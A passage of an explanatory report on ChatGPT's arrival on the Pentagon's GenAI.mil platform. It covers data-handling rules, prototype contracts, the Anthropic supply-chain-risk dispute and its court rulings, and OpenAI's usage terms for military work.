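# OpenAI's plan to launch ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July 2026, and what followed

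## GenAI.mil and the rules for sensitive unclassified data

On 16 June 2026, Mohammed Husain of OpenAI told a conference in Arlington, Virginia, that ChatGPT would soon go live on GenAI.mil, the website where US Department of Defense staff can use generative AI. OpenAI gave the date as "early July", according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). The department launched it as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August, about eight weeks late.

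In 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order rebranding the Department of Defense as the Department of War, and its press releases now use that name. Officially changing the name requires an act of Congress, as Vincent noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). "The Pentagon", strictly the name of the headquarters, is common shorthand for the department.

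### The platform and its launch

GenAI.mil gives staff government versions of commercial chatbots, programs that draft text, summarize documents and answer questions. Two parts of the Pentagon help run it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) works with the AI companies. According to Google Cloud (2025), the CDAO chose Google's Gemini for Government as the platform's first product. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which launched the platform, is part of the research and engineering office, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, heads that office.

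About 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors may use the platform. They need a common access card, which is the department's smart identity card, and a connection to its nonclassified network, as Lopez reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025). About 1.1 million had logged in by early February 2026.

The platform opened on 9 December 2025. Michael announced that day that everyone in the workforce would have AI on their desktop by the end of the week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Some Pentagon employees had already seen a pop-up inviting them to try a new AI tool and wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test. Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that the tool was real. Hegseth expected every member of the department to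 log in and start using it immediately, and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

At first, GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for Government, which could draw its answers from uploaded documents (retrieval-augmented generation) and check them against Google Search. In its launch release, the Department of War claimed that the link to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". That was too strong, and the tool came with a reminder to double-check everything it produced. Hegseth's launch memorandum described Gemini as the first of several applications (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). The CDAO already had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as well as Google, but no other company's model appeared for nearly nine months. ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok, the chatbot that began at Elon Musk's xAI,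 then arrived on the same day.

### What staff used before

The military had chatbots before GenAI.mil. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network. Airmen and Space Force members had developed it on a software platform based at the laboratory's site in Rome, New York, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*. It drew 80,000 users in its first three months and about 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army, which had its own tool, CamoGPT, blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. Some staff also used Ask Sage, another platform approved for sensitive government data. The Marine Corps had no service-wide tool. Captain Christopher Clark, its AI lead, called GenAI.mil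 "the first true enterprise solution for Marines" in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform*.

The Air Force shut NIPRGPT down on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. A spokesperson described NIPRGPT as a pathfinder that had collected real-world usage data and informed the Pentagon's wider approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Users lost their chat histories, and their uploaded files did not move to GenAI.mil automatically. The Air Force had offered no export tool when DefenseScoop reported on the shutdown memo.

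The services then adopted the new platform within a few weeks of one another:

- The Marine Corps made GenAI.mil its standard platform in an order signed on 21 January 2026, the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026). Marines, civilians and contractors may use it on government-furnished equipment, and they may keep using CamoGPT and other approved systems.
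- The Navy went further. A January memorandum made GenAI.mil mandatory across the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, and gave commands until 30 April to move, as reported in Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).
- The Air Force, Space Force and Army declared for the platform on social media in late January. The Army did not cut off access to its older models.
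- The Coast Guard held back. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, although its staff could reportedly reach GenAI.mil from their work devices.

By early February, five of the six services had adopted the platform in preference to older systems, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop. The same article, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, also reported complaints about the speed of the rollout. Users and outside experts worried about data leaks and too little training, and officials asked why the Pentagon was paying for a platform that overlapped with the services' existing tools. The department said little about how it was dealing with these concerns.

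The consolidation made a place on GenAI.mil more valuable to OpenAI. A company with a model there could reach most of the military through one website, and at least one large in-house competitor was gone.

### Controlled unclassified information

Much of the Pentagon's office work involves controlled unclassified information, or CUI. This is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Only people with a lawful government purpose may have it, and an agency must review it before any public release, according to the Department of Defense's *CUI Basics for Congress* (2023).

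A sergeant's personnel file can be CUI because the Privacy Act protects its contents. A military lawyer's advice to a commander, a technical drawing of a weapon part, or a draft procurement document that would give one bidder an advantage can also be CUI. A chatbot that could not accept CUI would be of limited use for the planning, logistics and administrative work that the Pentagon wants GenAI.mil to support.

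GenAI.mil's approval for controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not cover all CUI. The Marine Corps order of January 2026 allowed CUI on the platform but barred personally identifiable information, protected health information and anything classified. Navy guidance had the same bar on personal and health data when Military Times reported on the ChatGPT launch at the end of August. Under those rules, a Marine clerk could have asked the platform to edit a supply plan marked as CUI, but not to summarize a sergeant's personnel file.

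The rule has since loosened, at least for Marines. The *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* page on the Semper Admin Portal, an online reference for Marines, now lists 36 permitted categories of personal data, including Social Security numbers, home addresses and military records. Health records and classified information are still prohibited, but the boundary is awkward in places, since the guidance permits "medical information" and prohibits "medical records". The portal received the new authorization on 29 November 2026, which may not be the date it took effect.

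### The Impact Levels

A cloud service's Impact Level, its rating on the Pentagon's scale for cloud security, determines whether it may hold CUI. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs Pentagon networks, defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The level depends on how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, corrupted it or made it unavailable.

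| Level | Data it admits | Who may share the cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Information cleared for public release, and some other unclassified information of low sensitivity that is not CUI | Any customer of the provider, including the public |
| IL4 | CUI and other nonpublic mission data | Mainly US government bodies and the contractors that support them |
| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and data from unclassified national security systems | A federal government community or the Pentagon alone |
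| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | A federal government community or the Pentagon alone, on dedicated infrastructure |

There is no IL1 or IL3 because DISA folded them into IL2 and IL4 some years ago, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains.

The Pentagon accredited both Gemini for Government and ChatGPT Mil at IL5, the highest level for services that hold only unclassified data. IL4 services may also hold CUI, and the official responsible for the information decides which level it needs. Unlike IL4 services, IL5 services may hold data from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. IL5 also starts from a stricter set of controls, the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the government-wide program for vetting cloud services. IL4 can start from FedRAMP's "Moderate" standard. The Pentagon adds its own requirements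 to both. An IL5 platform therefore suits a workforce of 3 million whose documents vary widely in sensitivity, because users don't have to separate IL4 material from IL5 material before pasting it in.

The rating concerns data protection, not whether a chatbot's answers are right. The Marine Corps order makes each user accountable for checking those answers.

The level above IL5 is IL6, which DISA defines as admitting information up to secret, over private connections to the military's secret network. DISA's guide does not list an "IL7" and leaves missions above secret to other policies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put AI on "Impact Level 6" and "Impact Level 7" networks, but the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* does not define the second term. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears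 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which is probably the best available definition. Those agreements concern classified networks, while ChatGPT Mil is for the unclassified one.

### Why the public ChatGPT is off limits for CUI

A Pentagon employee who pastes a document into the public version of ChatGPT sends it to a company's computers, outside the department's control. If the document contains controlled unclassified information (CUI), this breaks the rules even if nobody else sees the text. According to The JAG Reporter, an Air Force legal journal, Pentagon instruction DoDI 5200.48 requires staff to handle CUI only on department systems or approved contractor systems. The journal warns that a language model may disclose sensitive information to third parties, and that someone may use the information for purposes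 other than the one for which it was provided.

The Pentagon applied this to chatbots in interim guidance in 2023. The guidance did not ban public AI tools, but it barred staff from entering classified information, CUI, or anything else without prior approval for public release. Captain M. Xavier Lugo of the Navy, who led the Pentagon's generative AI task force at the time, still saw a use for public tools in first drafts of documents unrelated to operations. He worried that outsiders might use clever questions to extract what other people had typed into a model, according to DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. The Marine Corps order of January 2026 still cites the 2023 guidance.

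The National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises how federal agencies handle CUI, followed with a government-wide rule on 30 March 2026. The rule prohibited staff from entering CUI into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled", connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or otherwise connects to environments below the standards for protecting CUI (ISOO, 2026).

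The first of those conditions, read literally, could also apply to GenAI.mil, because Gemini consults Google Search there, but the rest of the notice suggests a narrower reading. ISOO describes systems that take in outside information, such as public web data, but keep what the user enters inside a boundary set by the administrator. It notes that this design is common where data needs protection. GenAI.mil appears to be intended as such a system, although the notice does not name it.

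ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026), citing Politico, describes a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency outside the Pentagon, who had asked for permission to experiment with a public AI platform. Security controls flagged sensitive but unclassified contracting information during that use, and the agency opened an internal review. Since this happened at an agency that helps protect the government's computers, a written rule alone probably won't keep 3 million less specialized users from putting CUI into public tools.

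The Pentagon responded by giving staff a similar product in an environment where controlled unclassified information (CUI) is allowed. OpenAI could not simply open its existing service to military users, because CUI "cannot be on a commercial model", a defense official told Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The GenAI.mil version therefore needed an environment separate from the public one.

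## From a 2025 prototype contract to the February 2026 announcement

### The end of the ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies for customers seemed to exclude a product like ChatGPT Mil. They prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote the policies and removed the mention of "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version still prohibited people from using the service to harm themselves or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

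OpenAI did not announce the change. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first said the rewrite was meant to set universal principles that people could easily remember, and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. The company then gave a more specific reason. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for breakthrough technologies, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by Army Technology that the old policy left it unclear whether the word "military" ruled out such work.

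Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much of what armed forces do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the narrower ban on weapons might still let OpenAI support the systems around them, such as command and control. Later events have supported her reading. A chatbot that drafts supply plans is not a weapon, but the earlier ban on "military and warfare" would seemingly have excluded it.

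It is unclear how much the old ban had restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Judging by some of the custom chatbots built on ChatGPT, military staff also seemed to be using it for paperwork already. The new policy probably mattered more for what OpenAI could openly sell to the Pentagon.

### OpenAI for Government and the June 2025 award

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on 16 June 2025, seventeen months after it changed the policy. OpenAI (2025) described the program as bringing together its existing public-sector work, including ChatGPT Gov, its product for government agencies, and partnerships with NASA, the Treasury, the national laboratories and the Air Force Research Laboratory, the home of NIPRGPT. It offered agencies its most capable models in secure environments, hands-on support, advance notice of what was coming and,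 on a limited basis, custom models for national security.

The first new partnership was a pilot program with the CDAO, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI wrote that it would help transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations", citing health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. The Pentagon's award notice, in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes prototypes of frontier AI, meaning AI at the level of the most capable general-purpose models available, to address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's examples mainly cover the enterprise half, so the notice is the better guide to what the Pentagon was buying.

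OpenAI required all uses to comply with its usage policies, which an OpenAI official said still prohibited the development or use of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*.

A CDAO official told the same outlet that the project would go beyond the language models the Pentagon already had and "prototype agentic workflows", in which AI systems called agents carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. On 14 July 2025 the office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside OpenAI's, each with a $200 million ceiling. It again said the aim was to develop agents, with potential uses in warfighting, intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025).

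At the time, the CDAO was separately giving the Pentagon's central staff and the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, everyday access to chatbots through an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage. GenAI.mil did not open until December. A chatbot for 3 million people was therefore not an obvious result of the June award, but the award gave OpenAI a working relationship with the CDAO, which later helped bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil.

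### How a prototype agreement works

The June award was an "other transaction agreement" for a prototype. Such agreements are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for US government purchasing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that officials and the company negotiate the terms from a "blank sheet of paper." These agreements are meant to attract companies that don't normally sell to the military and may dislike its rules on accounting or intellectual property. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them the default for projects that follow the Pentagon's fast-track process for software.

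Under the law, a prototype can be a new invention or a novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes. Adapting a commercial language model for military staff fits the second description.

GAO warns that these flexible agreements can leave the government with less insight into a contractor's costs and reduce accountability and transparency. Poulson notes in an article about OpenAI and US Cyber Command that they are also exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website. This makes it harder for outsiders to see what the Pentagon has paid.

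A prototype can be worth much more to a company than its initial funding. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the work succeeds, it may award the follow-on production work to the same company without another competition. HigherGov's procurement record of the agreement, *HQ08832590012*, lists OpenAI's award as competed, so OpenAI could probably benefit from this. Even the Pentagon does not know how often prototypes lead to production. GAO found that the department does not systematically track the standard contracts that result from them.

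### How much money, and for how long

The $200 million figure is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon can pay under the current agreement. When it made the award, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

On the figures available, OpenAI's award looks much like other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often have huge headline values but guarantee only a small share of the money, although Breaking Defense contrasted it with them. As of 31 March 2026, nine months in, HigherGov still showed about $2.0 million obligated. The database gave the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, up from $1,999,998 at the start, and the $200 million appeared only in the text of the original announcement. Anthropic's parallel agreement also began at $1,999,998, according to HigherGov. The Pentagon may have committed more to OpenAI since March or through other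 agreements, but there is no good basis for treating the $200 million as revenue received.

Published accounts also disagree about the contract's length. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) calls it a one-year contract, while The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives it two years. The procurement record explains the difference. The agreement started on 16 June 2025 and was due to end on 15 June 2026, but by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended it to 15 June 2027. The original award notice estimated completion in July 2026, a few weeks after the first end date in the record. Anthropic described its own award as a two-year agreement from the outset, and the extension may simply have brought OpenAI's into line.

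### What the four companies agreed to do

The public announcements in 2025 contained few details about the work. A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit led to the release of more than 400 pages of contract documents in 2026, with much of the text blacked out by the government, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Intercept discloses that it sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. The contract language it quotes is useful even to readers who disagree with its interpretation.

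All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. But the contracts cover a good deal of advice and teaching as well as software:

- The companies and the Pentagon would share information in both directions. The Pentagon could provide datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would provide access to their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading.
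- Company staff would give presentations and seminars. Engineers and policy experts from all four would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real-world scenarios. One document assigned Google several seminars on "responsible AI".
- The companies would take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". They would predict the dangers that the next frontier models might bring, so that the Pentagon could prepare for them.

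For example, the Pentagon could give a company test questions drawn from intelligence work, and the company could report how well its newest model answers them and then improve the model. The contracts call this kind of process "iterative refinement" and list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas for it. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

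Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published passages clearly support her claim of close collaboration. They don't mention targeting or killing, so that part of her claim is an inference from phrases such as "warfighting" and "autonomous systems". It could still be right, because much of the text is redacted.

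Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, focused on risk forecasting. A company that reports on the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest, since it has reason to play down any danger that might delay a sale. Khlaaf argued that the forecasts published so far contain little evidence and dwell on speculative threats and a supposed arms race, and wanted independent assessments instead. But developers know about their unreleased models before anyone else does, which is roughly the justification given in the contracts for the forecasting exercises. The Pentagon could use the companies' forecasts and still pay outsiders to check them.

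OpenAI's spokesperson Nate Evans replied that its tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defense, and refuse uses that cross the company's published red lines. The other three companies did not comment. Anthropic had already made some of the arrangement public when it announced its award. It described prototypes fine-tuned (further trained) on Pentagon data, an exchange of technical insights and performance data, and the use of its risk forecasting to anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. The contracts added detail and showed that all four companies had made similar commitments.

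On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document agreeing to an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, The Intercept reported. The two sides dispute whether the final text included a clause on minimizing refusals (cases where a model declines a request). They announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February.

### The announcements of 9 February 2026

In its release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the Pentagon wrote mostly about the platform, praising its rapid adoption and "100% uptime since launch". It promised little about ChatGPT beyond integrating OpenAI's models and making them available to the whole workforce.

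The details came from OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The company would deploy a custom version of ChatGPT, approved for the Pentagon's unclassified work, to help with four kinds of task:

- summarizing and analyzing policy and guidance
- drafting and reviewing documents for procurement and contracts
- producing internal reports and compliance checklists
- supporting research, planning, administration and "mission support"

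The first three are ordinary office work, but the fourth is much wider, since planning and mission support could include the logistics of a training exercise or a combat operation. OpenAI also wrote that the models' safeguards supported "all lawful uses", the standard that lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits. The list is best read as examples, not as a promise that staff would use ChatGPT only for paperwork.

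OpenAI placed the system in "authorized government cloud infrastructure". It did not name the cloud provider or an Impact Level, whereas the Pentagon had specified IL5 when it announced its plans for xAI's models in December.

OpenAI committed to keeping data processed on GenAI.mil isolated in the government environment and to not using it to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Together, these commitments address the worry that Lugo had raised in 2023. The second is narrower than a promise never to train on the data. Read literally, it would allow OpenAI to use the data to train a model built only for the government, and the company does offer custom national security models. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI planned to do this, but a user who read it quickly might mistake the commitment for a complete ban on training.

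Neither announcement gave a launch date, and DefenseScoop noted the omission from the Pentagon's release at the time. OpenAI's wording made the omission easy to miss, because after writing that it "will deploy" the product, it switched to the present tense and described a system that "runs" in the government cloud and models "deployed on GenAI.mil". The product did not yet have the approval for unclassified work that OpenAI described. Work on the military version only began that February, according to Nextgov, and months of security testing followed.

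The announcements also didn't state the product's price or identify the contract that would pay for it. OpenAI wrote that it was building on its pilot program with the CDAO, and Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* traced the new version to OpenAI for Government and the 2025 award. These accounts connect ChatGPT Mil to the prototype agreement but don't establish that the agreement funded it.

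### The mistaken reports about Grok

The same Breaking Defense article reported that ChatGPT would join Gemini and Grok on the platform, and incorrectly said that the Pentagon had added Grok three days before Christmas. On that day, 22 December 2025, the War Department only announced an agreement with xAI, with initial deployment "targeted" for early 2026. OpenAI's announcement may have added to the confusion by referring to "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil" when Google was the only one there.

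In February, DefenseScoop correctly described Grok as promised and Gemini as the first model on the site. Both Vincent and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* confirm that Grok was added only when ChatGPT Mil was. Models from three of the four companies with prototype awards were missing in February 2026, although Breaking Defense had also concluded that only Anthropic's Claude was.

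## The terms on which OpenAI works for the military

The government authorized Anthropic's model Claude for sensitive unclassified data (Impact Levels 4 and 5) in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That was more than a year before ChatGPT Mil launched, but a dispute over contract terms kept Claude off GenAI.mil. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over those terms on 27 February 2026, and OpenAI signed an agreement the same day to put its own models on the military's classified networks.

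### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil in fall 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", regardless of the company's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

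That left many military uses open. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users already allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. This doesn't necessarily cross Anthropic's line, because a model can suggest a target while a person decides whether to strike it.

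Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. It objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes new kinds possible that the law does not yet address. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) explains that US agencies can lawfully buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, and that an AI system could combine a person's location, finances and search history into a detailed picture of their life. A promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule out such surveillance.

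On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. He later told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. As an example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two bans.

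The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued more broadly that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

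Michael's example is the Pentagon's best argument, since a commander may not have time to call a software company. But commanders would have needed to call only about exceptions to the two bans. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the bans, because it could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed it. The Pentagon could reasonably have decided to buy from someone else, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help it switch.

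### The supply chain risk designation

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

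Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained about the company's terms, its "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect the last complaint to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close".

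Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. They reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, writing that they looked like punishment for criticizing the government's position in the press, according to Good Morning America's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation for Anthropic* (2026). The government gave notice of an appeal a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

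On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims and called the government's broad measures "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by lawful means.

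The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court sole authority over designations under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. This left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. A week after Lin's August ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He was right, because Lin had no power over the second designation.

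The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

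The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, which the First Amendment does not protect in the same way. Michael's memo contains evidence for both views, because it lists both Anthropic's terms and its dealings with the press among his reasons.

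In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that words such as "sabotage" elsewhere in the definition limit "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, the law would not cover an honest contractor that openly enforces its terms. Her reading seems better to me in one respect, because every AI company trains its models to decline some requests, so the majority's definition could cover any of them.

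On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law therefore appears to remain in force in early December 2026, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

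Congress may also intervene. A defense bill pending in July would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the California hearing.

### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal hours after publicly supporting Anthropic's position. The company published excerpts of the agreement the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added new wording on surveillance on 2 March. It claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms, and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

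The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI then lists three red lines, uses that it will not permit. They are simpler and broader than the contract language it published:

| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract text forbids | What it leaves to existing law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and, under the March wording, intentional domestic surveillance | What counts as surveillance, and what the military may collect about Americans while targeting foreigners |
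| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing these weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | When human control is required |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring | Taking over high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules | Which decisions require approval |

Anthropic had wanted the contract to ban two uses, even where the law allowed them. OpenAI's contract mostly restates limits that already apply to the Pentagon, though the March wording on surveillance is a partial exception. OpenAI relies on its technical controls for additional protection.

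### Surveillance and purchased data

The February text required the military to handle private information in line with several intelligence laws and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. It also barred use for domestic law enforcement except where permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws. Critics immediately noticed that the text did not mention data the government buys. That omission could have left location records, web browsing data and financial information from data brokers "up for grabs", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*.

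Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract. The new wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" and "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal information. Axios reported the change before the parties had formally signed it. Altman admitted that rushing to announce the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

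The March wording directly addresses the gap that had worried Anthropic. The remaining objections mainly concern the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies often pick up Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, which they call incidental collection. The government considers this lawful and could argue that it isn't intentional surveillance of Americans. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, made a similar objection to the February text because it relied on Executive Order 12333, which permits such collection abroad.

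Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling a dossier on a private citizen from existing databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the published excerpts don't define "surveillance".

OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. This is less reassuring because OpenAI's account of the law was not fully accurate. Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security chief, was asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercially available data at scale, and she answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". A declassified 2022 intelligence report describes the Pentagon doing so. Senator Ron Wyden, who has investigated purchases of such data, says they have gone on for years.

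OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This would exclude some of the organizations best equipped for mass surveillance. But the affirmation is not in the two clauses that OpenAI published on 2 March, and Carson doubted that it was in the contract. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that excluding some intelligence activities would reduce the problem but not solve it, because other parts of the military can also analyze purchased data.

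### Autonomous weapons and changes in the law

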